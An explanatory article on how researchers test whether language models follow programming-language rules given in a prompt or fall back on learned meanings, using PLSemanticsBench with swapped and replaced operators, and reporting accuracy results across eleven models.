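# Learned priors as a confound in LLM evaluation: program execution with redefined symbols

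## Running a program by rules stated in the prompt

A large language model (LLM) learns patterns from very large amounts of text, including program code, and writes text in response to a request, called the prompt. Researchers often test LLMs on program execution by showing them a short program and asking what values its variables will hold at the end, without letting them run the code. Many models make almost no errors, but some of them fail when the prompt gives familiar symbols new meanings, such as using + for subtraction.

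Accuracy can drop sharply when the prompt changes what familiar symbols mean. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on PLSemanticsBench, a benchmark that pairs programs with written rules for running them. In one version of the test, DeepSeek's DS-Qwen 32B (2025) gave the right final values for 95% of 162 short programs when every symbol had its usual meaning, but for only 3% when common operators swapped meanings. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99% and 98% on the same two tests.

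The program's text is identical in both versions, and a subtraction is one operation just as an addition is, so program length doesn't explain such a drop. Someone who can run the usual version by hand needs more care to run the changed one, but no new skill. The failure therefore raises the question of how the model found the right answers when the symbols had their usual meanings.

### Reading a program step by step

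To predict a program's result, a reader does by hand what a computer does. The reader takes a statement, finds the rule for statements of that kind, carries it out, notes any change and moves on to whichever statement comes next. The notes make up the program state, that is, the values of all variables at a given moment of the run. A variable is a name under which the program stores a value. Take this program, in the style of the language C:

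```
a = 10;
b = 4;
c = a + b;
if (c < b) { ans = a * b; } else { ans = a - b; }
```

In C, the sign = means "work out the right-hand side and store the result under the name on the left", not that the two sides are equal. The sign * means multiplication. The last line compares c with b and runs only one of its two branches.

| Statement | What the reader does | Program state afterwards |
|---|---|---|
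| a = 10 | stores 10 in a | a = 10 |
| b = 4 | stores 4 in b | a = 10, b = 4 |
| c = a + b | looks up a and b, adds them, stores 14 in c | a = 10, b = 4, c = 14 |
| if (c < b) | finds that 14 < 4 is false, goes to the else branch | no change |
| ans = a - b | looks up a and b, subtracts, stores 6 in ans | a = 10, b = 4, c = 14, ans = 6 |

The run ends with c = 14 and ans = 6. The arithmetic is trivial, but execution is demanding because later steps depend on earlier ones. If the reader had written 3 for c, the comparison would have been true and ans would have become 40.

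Early models had trouble with this kind of bookkeeping. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) gave small artificial Python programs to a model with about 137 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). After extra training on such programs, the model solved 20% of the 200 test problems when it had to state the result at once, and 41.5% when it first wrote out a trace. A trace lists each executed line and the variables' values after it, much like the table above. The method needed enough training data. When Nye and colleagues trained on only 374 human-written problems, the model solved 10% with direct answers and 5% with traces.

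The intermediate steps a model writes before its answer are called a chain of thought. A user can ask for one in the prompt, but reasoning models are trained to write a long one by default. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls these models "reasoning systems". They use more computing power for each answer, which makes them more accurate at program execution. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 400 cases. On the shorter runs, it gave the right output in 93.0% of cases with reasoning set high and 46.2% with reasoning at the minimum.

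CRUXEval tests ordinary program execution with 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) reports accuracy of 99.12% for GPT-5.2 and 99.10% for Gemini 3 Pro on the CRUXEval functions it used. Longer runs are still harder, and GPT-5.6 Sol got 77.0% of them right in tests by Chen and colleagues.

Scores like these are informative only if the model has no tools. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Codoku* that a coding agent, a model with a shell and other software, can run the program and read off the answer. They think CRUXEval remains valuable for models without tools, but that its format no longer suits coding agents.

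### The rule for addition

Every row of the table relied on a rule that the reader already knew. A programming language's semantics are the rules that determine what each symbol and statement does, while its syntax determines only which sequences of symbols count as a program. Programmers rarely see the semantics of their language written out in full, but computer scientists can write them, and Thimmaiah and colleagues did so for C\*, a small language modelled on C. One of their two versions of the semantics consists of 78 small-step rules, each describing one elementary step of computation.

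*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) prints some of these rules beside descriptions in plain English. Under the addition rule, in essence, once both sides of a + expression are numbers, the result is their sum. In symbols, the rule is as follows.

$$\frac{v_3 = v_1 + v_2}{\langle v_1 + v_2,\ \sigma,\ \chi \rangle \rightarrow v_3}$$

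The line above the bar is a condition, and the line below is the step that the condition permits. The letters v₁, v₂ and v₃ stand for numbers, σ (sigma) for the program state, and χ (chi) for a record of the loops now running, which addition does not change. The arrow means "becomes".

The third line of the example takes four elementary steps if a reader follows the rules strictly. The addition rule works only on numbers, so the reader first applies the variable lookup rule twice, turning a into 10 and b into 4. The addition rule then applies with v₁ = 10 and v₂ = 4, and the expression becomes 14. Another rule stores 14 under the name c, which produces a new program state.

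The whole program takes fourteen steps: one for each of the first two lines, four for the sum, four for the comparison and the choice of branch, and four for the final subtraction. (The example omits the declaration that C\* also requires for every variable, which sets it to 0.) Only three steps, those for +, < and -, depend on the meaning of an operator. The rest look up a value, store one or choose a branch.

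In the addition rule, the plus sign below the bar is a symbol in the program's text, while the one above the bar is the arithmetic operation that the symbol stands for. Writing v₃ = v₁ - v₂ above the bar makes + mean subtraction without changing the line below. The third line of the example still takes four steps, and the only difference is that c receives 6 instead of 14.

### Why the meaning of a symbol can change

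A prompt can redefine a symbol because the link between a symbol and its meaning is a convention. Santoro, Lampinen and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence*, take this point from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that a symbol depends on an agreement among those who use it. Their example is a flag, whose cotton and ink don't tie it to any particular country. Similarly, the shape of + doesn't tie it to addition, and if all parties agree that it means another operation, the computation is just as well defined.

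Programmers regularly give existing operators new meanings. Python, C++, Haskell and several other languages allow this for values of a new type, which is called operator overloading. Thimmaiah and colleagues show a Python class, a type defined by the programmer, in which + returns the difference of two numbers, so 10 + 3 written with values of that class yields 7. Python accepts this unusual definition, and a reader who ignored it and added the numbers would be wrong about what the program does.

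In a test, the prompt establishes what the symbols mean. The instructions in PLSemanticsBench leave little doubt about which convention applies: "You will only use the rules described in the semantics I provide". Adding where the supplied rule calls for subtraction is therefore an error, not a reasonable reading of an ambiguous request.

Santoro and colleagues distinguish two abilities. The first is taking up a new convention, as when someone learns an unfamiliar word from its definition. Language models could already do this to some degree in 2021, and could conjugate and use an invented verb after seeing it defined. The second is changing the meaning of a symbol one already knows, and the researchers found it unclear whether any AI system of the time could do this as people do. They wanted a system that revises meanings on purpose and for a reason of its own. A redefined + requires much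 less, because someone else has already made the change and the model only has to follow it for the length of one program.

### Two hypotheses about a right answer

Models learn the usual meanings of program symbols before the task begins. During pre-training, the first main stage of training, a model learns patterns from billions or trillions of examples. In nearly all the program code among those examples, + between two whole numbers means addition. A learned prior is an expectation that a model acquired from its training data, such as the expectation that + will mean addition in the next program. Learned priors usually help, because without them every request about a program would have to include the semantics of the language.

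They also allow two explanations of the same correct answer. The model may apply the rules given in the prompt, including the one that defines +, or it may apply meanings learned in training, in which case the prompt's definition of + makes little difference. Marinov and colleagues frame their study around the same two possibilities.

Ordinary tests cannot show whether a model is using the supplied rules or the learned meanings, because the two agree. A model that follows the addition rule computes 10 + 4 and stores 14 in c. A model that ignores the rule and uses the learned meaning of + also stores 14, takes the same branch and ends with ans = 6. The correct answer is equally likely in both cases, so correct answers of this kind, however many, are not evidence for one over the other. Mistakes are hardly more informative, because a model can lose track of a variable or make an arithmetic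 error whichever source its meanings come from.

The learned prior is thus a confound, a second cause that could produce the same test result as the ability the testers want to measure. This problem is common in language model testing. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about what the benchmark is supposed to measure. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence about construct validity. The review also describes a difficulty that closely resembles this one. In tests of commonsense reasoning, it can be hard to separate a model's reasoning from what it already knows.

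Thimmaiah and colleagues tested models with and without the rules in the prompt, but the results don't clearly show whether the models used the rules. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, predicted every final state correctly with the small-step rules in the prompt, but it did just as well with no rules at all, so its perfect score is not evidence that it used them. DS-Qwen 32B improved from 84% to 95% with the rules, and Thimmaiah and colleagues treat such a gain as a sign that a model conditions its reasoning on the semantics. But its score fell to 3% when the operators exchanged meanings. The rules may have helped it in some other way, perhaps by specifying details for which it had no strong prior, such as the starting value of a declared variable.

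A program can separate the hypotheses if they lead to different answers on it. If the prompt defines + as subtraction and changes nothing else, a model that applies the given rule stores 6 in c, while a model that applies the learned meaning stores 14.

The two hypotheses are extremes, and a real model may fall between them. It could follow the supplied rule at most steps and revert to the usual meaning at a few, and a single lapse is often enough to make the final state wrong. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of following the rules at each operator, independently of the others, and any lapse does so. On a program that applies twenty operators, it would reach the correct final state only about 36% of the time.

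## How the redefinition test is built

Thimmaiah and colleagues give models the 492 programs in PLSemanticsBench together with written rules, which they change in some versions of the prompt. They compare each answer with one from an interpreter, software that runs a program statement by statement. In the 2025 version of *PLSemanticsBench*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model could replace an interpreter, which would let people try out a new programming language before anyone had written the software to run it. The 2026 version uses the same material to test whether models follow the supplied rules or their learned priors.

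### A small language in two notations

C\* has whole-number variables, arithmetic, comparisons, logical operators, if-else branches and while loops. It also has commands to end the program (halt), leave a loop (break) or skip to the next round of a loop (continue). It has no functions or arrays. Braces mark the start and end of each block of code, whereas Python uses indentation. Thimmaiah and colleagues avoided a Python-like language because a model would first have to work out the program's structure from its indentation, and the score would partly depend on that ability.

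The 78 small-step rules divide a single addition among three rules: one works on the left side, one works on the right side, and one computes the sum. The other notation comes from the K framework, a system for defining programming languages. Its version of addition is one line:

```
rule I1 + I2 => I1 +Int I2
```

Here I1 and I2 stand for whole numbers, the arrow again means "becomes", and +Int is the framework's own addition of whole numbers. The framework evaluates both sides of the + automatically, so this needs no extra rules. Because each K rule handles more steps, 36 numbered rules are enough for the whole language. Replacing +Int with -Int makes + mean subtraction.

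Using both notations shows whether a result depends on how the rules are written. However, the notations differ in more than the size of their steps. Large K definitions of C, Java and Python already exist, and the 2025 paper suggests that models may therefore know the K notation better.

The K framework can also build an interpreter from a set of K rules. Thimmaiah and colleagues used one to compute the correct answers for the K prompts, and wrote their own for the small-step prompts. When they change the rules, the interpreter runs the programs under the new ones, so nobody has to work out hundreds of new answers by hand.

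### What the prompt contains

The prompt first assigns the model the role of an interpreter. The small-step version then gives the grammar of C\*, the rules and the program, in that order. The K version combines the grammar and rules in one definition. The instructions restrict the model to the supplied rules and include the sentence "Assume all the rules in the semantics I give are correct."

The model must then state the final value of every declared variable in a fixed format. It can also answer that the program never ends or contains an error. One worked example shows the format with a program that sets a to 10, b to 23 and c to 12 and stores the sum of a and b in ans. The expected answer lists 10, 23, 12 and 33. When + and - exchange meanings, the program's last line has to write the sum with a minus sign for the example to be correct.

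Apart from the rules themselves, nothing in the instructions indicates that familiar symbols have new meanings. In a plain-language summary, Thimmaiah and colleagues write that they "secretly rewrite the rules". The new definitions are visible, but the model has to pick out, from dozens of rules, that + now means subtraction. It can fail by missing the change, or by picking it up and later reverting to the usual meaning. The final answer alone often doesn't show which happened.

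Four of the eleven models do not write a long chain of thought by default. Thimmaiah and colleagues tested each of them in two ways, once asking only for the answer and once asking for step-by-step reasoning first. For the seven reasoning models, they averaged the results of three runs.

### Three sets of programs

The programs come from three sources, and their length increases from one set to the next.

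| Program set | Programs | Median lines of code | Median statements executed | Median assignments executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-Written | 162 | 19 | 20 | 9 |
| LLM-Translated | 165 | 106 | 180 | 62 |
| Fuzzer-Generated | 165 | 794 | 190 | 86 |

For the Human-Written set, the researchers adapted C++ solutions to programming exercises. One exercise is to sum the even numbers from 3 to 8. The researchers removed the function around the solution, wrote the inputs 3 and 8 directly into the program and turned its for loop into a while loop, since C\* has no for loops. The resulting program has 19 lines, executes 29 statements and ends with a sum of 18, which matches the exercise's published test. In this set, they also replaced meaningful variable names with random strings, because a name such as maxIter reveals what the variable is for.

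The LLM-Translated programs began as C++ solutions to problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. A Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters translated them into C\*, and the researchers kept only translations that ran correctly on a test case.

A fuzzer, a tool that generates random programs, produced the third set. It chooses an assignment 40% of the time, a while loop 30% of the time and an if-else branch 20% of the time, and makes loops and branches less likely as nesting gets deeper. It also adds a counter to every loop so that the loop eventually stops. These programs have no purpose from which a model could guess the result. The median Fuzzer-Generated program has more than seven times as many lines as the median LLM-Translated one but executes only slightly more statements, because much of its code lies in branches and loops that never run.

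Thimmaiah and colleagues tested all eleven models on the Human-Written set. They tested only three of the best models on the two longer sets, and only on the final-state task, in which the model predicts every variable's value at the end.

### Exchanging the meanings of operators

In the standard condition, every symbol has its usual meaning. In the swap condition (KeywordSwap in the papers), twelve operators exchange meanings in pairs. The table gives an example for each pair.

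| Operators that exchange meanings | Example | Usual result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| + and - | 10 + 4 | 14 | 6 |
| * and / | 10 * 4 | 40 | 2 |
| < and > | 10 < 4 | false | true |
| <= and >= | 10 <= 4 | false | true |
| == (equal) and != (not equal) | 10 == 4 | false | true |
| && (and) and \|\| (or) | true && false | false | true |

Division in C\* drops the remainder, so 10 * 4 gives 2 after the swap. The other symbols keep their meanings: = stores a value, % gives the remainder of a division, and ! means "not". The words if, else, while, halt, break and continue do not change either.

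The short program from the previous section shows the effect.

```
a = 10;
b = 4;
c = a + b;
if (c < b) { ans = a * b; } else { ans = a - b; }
```

| Part of the program | What the reader does under the swapped rules | New value |
|---|---|---|
| c = a + b | subtracts 4 from 10 | c = 6 |
| if (c < b) | checks whether 6 is greater than 4, finds that it is, and takes the first branch | none |
| ans = a * b | divides 10 by 4 and drops the remainder | ans = 2 |

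The run ends with c = 6 and ans = 2 instead of c = 14 and ans = 6, and it no longer enters the else branch.

A reader who understands the new rules can still forget one of them for a moment. The next table shows the final values of c and ans after each such slip.

| New meaning that the reader forgets | c | ans |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6 | 2 |
| only that of < | 6 | 14 |
| only that of * | 6 | 40 |
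| only that of + | 14 | 2 |
| only that of - | 6 | 2 |
| all four | 14 | 6 |

A reader who forgets the new meaning of < takes the else branch, where the minus sign now adds 10 and 4. Forgetting the new * produces 40. A reader who forgets only the new + gets 14 instead of 6 for c, but still gets the right value for ans, because both numbers are greater than 4 and the program takes the same branch.

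Thimmaiah and colleagues therefore count a final state as correct only if every variable has the right value. If they had checked only ans, the reader who added 10 and 4 would have passed. Scoring each variable separately would also be too generous, since the reader who ignored all four new meanings would get half credit for having a and b right. In the swap condition with small-step rules, DS-Qwen 32B got an average of 36% of each program's variables right but the whole final state right in only 3% of programs.

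Even the strict score can miss a mistake. Forgetting the new meaning of `-` has no effect here, because the program never reaches the `else` branch. A correct final state shows that the reader made no mistake that affected the result, but it doesn't show whether the reader remembered rules that the run did not need.

The last row of the table shows a prior-consistent error, a wrong answer that would be right if the symbols had kept their usual meanings. It is more informative than an arbitrary wrong answer because a random slip in arithmetic is unlikely to produce exactly those values. The benchmark's accuracy score treats a final state of c = 14 and ans = 6 the same as any other incorrect state.

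Swapped operators can also change how much of a program runs. The program that adds the even numbers from 3 to 8 repeats its loop while i <= r, with i starting at 3 and r equal to 8. If its text stays the same, the condition now requires i to be at least 8, so the loop never starts and the sum stays at 0. A reader who follows the new rules therefore has less work than in the standard condition, with 8 statements to execute instead of 29. A reader who relies on the usual meanings still goes through all six rounds of the loop and gets 18.

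### Replacing the symbols

A low score in the swap condition has at least two possible explanations. The model may have used the usual meaning of + instead of the one in the prompt. Or it may be bad at executing programs with any unfamiliar definitions, even when it has no prior expectation of what the symbols mean.

The new-symbol condition, called KeywordObf in the papers, helps to separate these explanations. Thimmaiah and colleagues replaced the operators and the control words, such as while and break, with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, an ancient alphabet that rarely appears in training data. The rules in the prompt define each letter. For example, the + in a + b is replaced by a letter that the rules define as addition. Marinov and colleagues later used other signs for the same purpose, such as ★ for +.

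The model must take the symbols' meanings from the prompt in both conditions, but only the swap condition uses familiar symbols whose learned meanings conflict with the prompt. If a model does well with new symbols and badly with swapped ones, unfamiliar definitions alone can't explain its difficulty, and conflict with a learned prior becomes a much more likely cause. If its accuracy falls by about the same amount in both conditions, there is little reason to blame the conflict.

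The comparison is not perfectly controlled because the conditions differ in other ways. The swap condition changes twelve operators and leaves the control words alone, while the new-symbol condition replaces nearly everything that tells the reader what to do, which should make it harder. Rare letters can also increase the number of tokens in the prompt, a possible problem that Thimmaiah and colleagues examined separately.

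Another difference makes the new-symbol condition easier. Its programs still compute what they computed before, so the correct answer for the short example is still c = 14 and ans = 6. Variable declarations, braces, parentheses and numbers also keep their usual form. A model that recognises a counting loop could guess that the letter between i and 1 means addition, and it would usually be right. In the swap condition, the same kind of guess gives the wrong answer. Good results with new symbols are therefore weaker evidence that a model used the rules than good results with swapped symbols.

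### Three tasks

In the final-state task, called PredState in the papers, the model gives only the values at the end of the run. It can find them by any method, including recognising what the program is for and computing the result directly. Two other tasks test the model on the steps of the run.

In the rule-choice task (PredRule), the model receives one statement together with the program state just before it, and must list the rules that carry it out, in order. The prompt's own example is a loop that should repeat while n <= 0, with n equal to 100. Six small-step rules apply:

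1. Rule 67 opens the loop.
2. Rule 68 begins work on the condition.
3. Rule 32 turns to the left side of <=.
4. Rule 1 looks up n and finds 100.
5. Rule 35 makes the comparison false.
6. Rule 69 leaves the loop.

The researchers wanted to test a model's choice of rules separately from how well it tracks changing values, so they replaced the bodies of loops and branches with a halt command. This way, no variable changes during execution. They took at most ten statements from each Human-Written program, each requiring a different sequence of rules.

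This task depends less on overriding learned meanings than the final-state task does. A model can choose the rules for a + b by finding those that contain +, without working out whether the result is 14 or 6. This is harder with comparisons, because their outcome determines which rule comes next. A model that uses the old meaning of < instead of the new one may skip a loop it should have entered.

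The trace task (PredTrace) combines both kinds of work. The model must list every rule that the run uses and the values of all the variables after each one. Even the short program in the prompt's example, which declares two variables, sets one to 0 and halts inside a loop, needs ten entries. The whole list must match the interpreter's, so one wrong rule or value makes the answer wrong. A low score may therefore reflect the length of the required answer more than difficulty with the meanings of symbols.

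In all three tasks, accuracy is the percentage of exactly correct answers. Answers in the wrong format count as incorrect.

### Two difference scores

Thimmaiah and colleagues use two differences in accuracy to compare prompts. The first measures the effect of supplying the standard rules, and they call it semantic conditioning:

$$\Delta_{\text{cnd}} = \text{accuracy with standard rules} - \text{accuracy without rules}$$

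For DS-Qwen 32B on the Human-Written programs with small-step rules, the score is 95 - 84 = +11 percentage points. Only the final-state task allows this comparison, because a model can't list numbered rules it hasn't received.

A positive value means the model did better with the longer prompt. The prompt without rules also leaves out the grammar of C\*, so the difference measures the combined effect of the grammar and the rules. Models that already score close to 100% without rules have almost no room to improve, so a value near zero does not show that they ignore the rules.

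The other score measures the effect of changing the symbols or their meanings. Its name is semantic shift sensitivity:

$$\Delta_{\text{is}} = \text{accuracy in a changed condition} - \text{accuracy in the standard condition}$$

Both accuracies must come from the same notation. With small-step rules, DS-Qwen 32B's accuracy changes by 3 - 95 = -92 points in the swap condition and by 77 - 95 = -18 points with new symbols. Unfamiliar definitions alone lower accuracy far less than the swap does, which is the pattern to expect if learned meanings are interfering.

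These scores are hard to compare across models that start from different levels. When the models answered directly with small-step rules, Meta's Llama-3.3 70B fell 20 points, from 25% in the standard condition to 5% in the swap condition, and GPT-5-mini fell 21 points, from 100% to 79%. Yet Llama lost four-fifths of its correct answers, while GPT-5-mini lost about one-fifth. A model that gets 25% right in the standard condition cannot lose more than 25 points, however strongly it depends on the usual meanings.

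## How far accuracy falls, and for which models

On short programs, redefining familiar operators makes some models, such as DS-Qwen 32B, fail almost completely but barely affects Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the other nine models that Thimmaiah and colleagues tested had results much closer to DS-Qwen 32B's than to Gemini's.

### Short programs

The table gives final-state accuracy on the Human-Written programs for six of the eleven models. DS-Qwen 32B is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further on reasoning generated by its larger R1 model. QwQ 32B is a reasoning model of the same size from Alibaba, which also makes Qwen, and o3-mini is a small reasoning model from OpenAI. The Llama-3.3 70B results are for the prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

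| Model | K rules: standard | K rules: swap | K rules: new symbols | Small-step: standard | Small-step: swap | Small-step: new symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B, step by step | 75% | 3% | 56% | 77% | 2% | 48% |
| DS-Qwen 32B | 93% | 21% | 72% | 95% | 3% | 77% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 71% | 82% | 98% | 7% | 86% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 41% | 84% | 100% | 63% | 95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 79% | 94% | 100% | 79% | 99% |
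| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 97% | 94% | 99% | 98% | 100% |

Chance variation between runs is far too small to explain the large drops. For the reasoning models, the standard deviation across runs was usually below 2 points and never exceeded 5.2.

The lowest scores may be what a model gets by ignoring the new meanings. Two other DeepSeek models, DS-Llama 70B and DS-Qwen 14B, scored 2% in the swap condition with both notations, or about three of 162 programs. With small-step rules, neither model's score changed between runs. A few programs probably end in the same state whether or not the operators exchange meanings, and a model that ignored the swap would get exactly those right.

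GPT-5-mini and o3-mini made no errors with the standard small-step rules. After the swap, GPT-5-mini failed on about one program in five and o3-mini on more than one in three. Both still gave the right final state for many programs, so they can follow the swapped rules.

With small-step rules in the swap condition, GPT-5-mini got only about 30% of the variables right in the programs it failed. This figure is calculated from its overall results, in which it got an average of 85% of each program's variables right and every variable right in 79% of programs. The same calculation gives 30% for o3-mini and 34% for DS-Qwen 32B. If GPT-5-mini usually made one isolated mistake, it should have got more variables right. Its failures look more like those of a model that hardly ever follows the new rules, although one early mistake in a loop condition can also make most of the variables in a short program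 wrong.

Every model scored lower with swapped symbols than with new ones, in both notations, except Gemini 2.5 Pro with K rules. For most models the gap was large. With small-step rules, QwQ 32B scored 86% with new symbols and 7% with swapped ones. It could therefore work with definitions that appeared only in the prompt, at least when the symbols had no familiar meaning.

The failed answers also point to interference from learned meanings. For the 2025 version of their paper, Thimmaiah and colleagues read a sample of failed answers from the swap condition and found that the models had failed mainly because they did not use the new meanings of well-known operators.

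The notation used for the rules made a large difference for some models, but not always in the same direction. After the operators were swapped, QwQ 32B scored 71% with K rules and 7% with small-step rules, while o3-mini did better with small-step rules. A single percentage for the effect of swapping operators can therefore be misleading, even for one model.

### Step-by-step reasoning

Asking for a chain of thought greatly improves ordinary program execution but doesn't help with swapped operators. The next table shows the accuracy of the four ordinary models, those not trained to reason at length, with K rules. Each cell gives the accuracy of direct answers first, then of answers after a chain of thought.

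| Model | Standard | Swap | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct 14B | 27% → 70% | 6% → 2% | 14% → 48% |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct 32B | 29% → 77% | 4% → 8% | 12% → 56% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 29% → 75% | 4% → 3% | 12% → 56% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% → 78% | 6% → 2% | 8% → 38% |

Across both notations, step-by-step reasoning added 36 to 52 percentage points to accuracy in the standard condition. In the swap condition, the models scored 4% to 6% with direct answers and 2% to 8% with reasoning. Seven of the eight swap scores were lower with reasoning, by a few programs at most.

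These results make sense if the models reasoned carefully but used the wrong meanings for the symbols. A model that applies the usual meaning of + on every line, writing "10 + 4 = 14", and tracks every value correctly will reliably end with a prior-consistent error.

With new symbols, step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 14 to 44 points, and Llama-3.3 70B went from 12% to 56% with K rules. Its chain of thought evidently helped it use definitions from the prompt, or at least work out the unfamiliar symbols from context. These gains are evidence against another possible explanation, that the models cannot use dozens of formal rules at all, with or without a chain of thought.

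After the swap, the reasoning models' accuracy ranged from near 0% to near 100%. With small-step rules, DS-Llama 70B fell from 89% to 2%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 98%. Model size doesn't explain the differences. With K rules, QwQ 32B scored 71% after the swap, while DS-Llama 70B, which has more than twice as many parameters, scored 2%.

### Longer programs

Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy holds up under the swap on shorter programs, but not on the longest ones. The next table shows results for the three models that Thimmaiah and colleagues also ran on the longer program sets.

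| Programs and model | K rules: standard | K rules: swap | K rules: new symbols | Small-step: standard | Small-step: swap | Small-step: new symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Translated, QwQ 32B | 83% | 31% | 61% | 82% | 4% | 63% |
| LLM-Translated, GPT-5-mini | 96% | 76% | 86% | 95% | 65% | 90% |
| LLM-Translated, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 85% | 91% | 94% | 87% | 93% |
| Fuzzer-Generated, QwQ 32B | 16% | 0% | 3% | 15% | 0% | 1% |
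| Fuzzer-Generated, GPT-5-mini | 51% | 14% | 23% | 55% | 17% | 23% |
| Fuzzer-Generated, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 26% | 49% | 69% | 39% | 47% |

On the LLM-Translated programs, the swap lowered Gemini's accuracy by 9 points with K rules and 7 with small-step rules. On the Fuzzer-Generated programs, it lowered accuracy by 43 and 30 points. New symbols also lowered accuracy on that set, by 20 and 22 points, so unfamiliar definitions alone considerably reduce accuracy there. The swap lowered accuracy more than new symbols did in every comparison in the table.

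The Fuzzer-Generated programs are hard for all three models even when symbols keep their usual meanings. They are also far longer. Marinov and colleagues count a median of 9,081 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), compared with 81 for the Human-Written set.

Rare lapses add up over a long run. If every lapse spoils the final state, a model with a 0.7% chance of reverting to an old meaning at each assignment would lose about 45% of its correct answers on the median Fuzzer-Generated program. Gemini lost a similar share, 43%, as its accuracy fell from 69% to 39%, but accumulated lapses alone probably don't explain its results.

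The same chance of reverting would lower accuracy on the median Human-Written program by about 6%, but Gemini lost only about 1% there with small-step rules. Gemini therefore probably had not only more opportunities to revert in the long programs, but also a higher chance of reverting at each one. More complicated expressions, or a greater distance from the rules in the prompt, may explain the higher rate.

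Gemini's scores on individual variables also suggest that the swap lowers accuracy more than new symbols do. With K rules on the Fuzzer-Generated set, Gemini got an average of 94% of each program's variables right in the standard condition, 85% with new symbols and 53% after the swap. With new symbols, its final state was often close to correct.

QwQ 32B's results on this set are harder to interpret. With small-step rules, its share of correct variables fell from 69% to 0% after the swap. On short programs, even models that almost never reached the right final state got about a third of the variables right, so a share of zero suggests an additional problem, such as unfinished or incorrectly formatted answers.

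The length and structure of programs affect accuracy in the standard condition too. Thimmaiah and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how the odds of a correct answer (the ratio of correct to incorrect answers) change with features of the program. On the Human-Written set, the most important feature was usually the depth of nested loops during the run. For Llama-3.3 70B with K rules and step-by-step reasoning, an increase in this depth from the 25th to the 75th percentile reduced the odds by 33%.

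On the Fuzzer-Generated set, the number of assignments executed mattered most in nearly all cases. With K rules, a similar increase in assignments was associated with 31% lower odds of a correct answer for GPT-5-mini and 21% lower odds for Gemini. Programs with more assignments also tend to be longer in other ways, so these estimates do not establish that the assignments themselves cause the errors.

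Supplying the standard rules helped on short programs but not on the longest ones. Gemini got 93% of the Human-Written programs right with no rules in the prompt, 100% with K rules and 99% with small-step rules. On the Fuzzer-Generated programs it got 73% right without rules and 69% with either notation. GPT-5-mini fell from 57% to 51% with K rules and 55% with small-step rules.

The rules also lowered accuracy for models that answered directly, even on short programs. Qwen2.5-Instruct 32B fell from 50% to 29% accuracy with K rules. If a model already knows how C-like programs work, a correct but long definition of the language may distract it more than inform it.

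### Choosing rules and writing traces

For the same six models, accuracy falls much less in the rule-choice task, which involves only one statement at a time, than in the final-state task.

| Model | K rules: standard | K rules: swap | K rules: new symbols | Small-step: standard | Small-step: swap | Small-step: new symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B, step by step | 69% | 46% | 50% | 28% | 28% | 17% |
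| DS-Qwen 32B | 79% | 66% | 65% | 47% | 38% | 38% |
| QwQ 32B | 92% | 85% | 76% | 49% | 44% | 41% |
| o3-mini | 93% | 65% | 84% | 80% | 72% | 67% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92% | 83% | 82% | 80% | 81% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 98% | 90% | 94% | 96% | 98% |

With small-step rules, the swap lowered DS-Qwen 32B's accuracy by only 9 points in this task, compared with 92 in the final-state task. This difference is expected if models often choose rules by matching symbols.

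There is also less evidence that conflict with learned meanings is the main problem. The clearest case of such conflict is o3-mini with K rules, which fell from 93% to 65% after the swap but only to 84% with new symbols. Most other models did about as badly with new symbols as with swapped ones, or worse. Gemini's largest loss, from 99% to 90%, came from new symbols. The drops in these other models look more like a general difficulty with changed rules.

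Changing the notation lowered QwQ 32B's accuracy more than changing the symbols did. Its accuracy fell from 92% with the standard K rules to 49% with the standard small-step rules, which usually require a longer list for each statement.

The trace task, which covers every step of a run, was too hard for nearly all the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score in any condition, 35%, which it reached with small-step rules both after the swap and with new symbols. It scored 32% with the standard rules, so changed meanings don't explain most of its failures. QwQ 32B got the final state right for 98% of programs with the standard small-step rules but produced no completely correct trace.

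QwQ 32B may find the result without applying the supplied rules one by one, or it may make a mistake somewhere in the long answer the task requires. The trace scores do not distinguish between these explanations.

Thimmaiah and colleagues conclude that following supplied rules over many steps is extremely fragile. The low scores fit that description, but they are weak evidence about learned priors, because most models scored almost as low in the standard condition. With K rules, the swap did clearly affect o3-mini, whose trace score fell from 19% to 3%, but QwQ 32B's fell only from 18% to 16%.

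### The drop reported in the abstract

In their abstract, Thimmaiah and colleagues report a smaller effect than many of their individual results show. They write that final-state accuracy of "up to 90%" under the standard rules falls "by as much as 40–60% points" when the rules change and programs become more complex. Several models scored between 98% and 100% under the standard rules. With small-step rules on the short programs, the swap lowered accuracy by 92 points for DS-Qwen 32B, 91 points for QwQ 32B and 87 points for DS-Llama 70B.

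The range in the abstract fits the average drop better than the maximum. Using step-by-step results for the four ordinary models, the average drop across all eleven models on the Human-Written programs is 57 points with K rules and 59 with small-step rules. But few models are close to that average. Only o3-mini dropped between 40 and 60 points with K rules, and only DS-Qwen 14B did with small-step rules. Most of the others lost over 60 points, and a few lost under 40.

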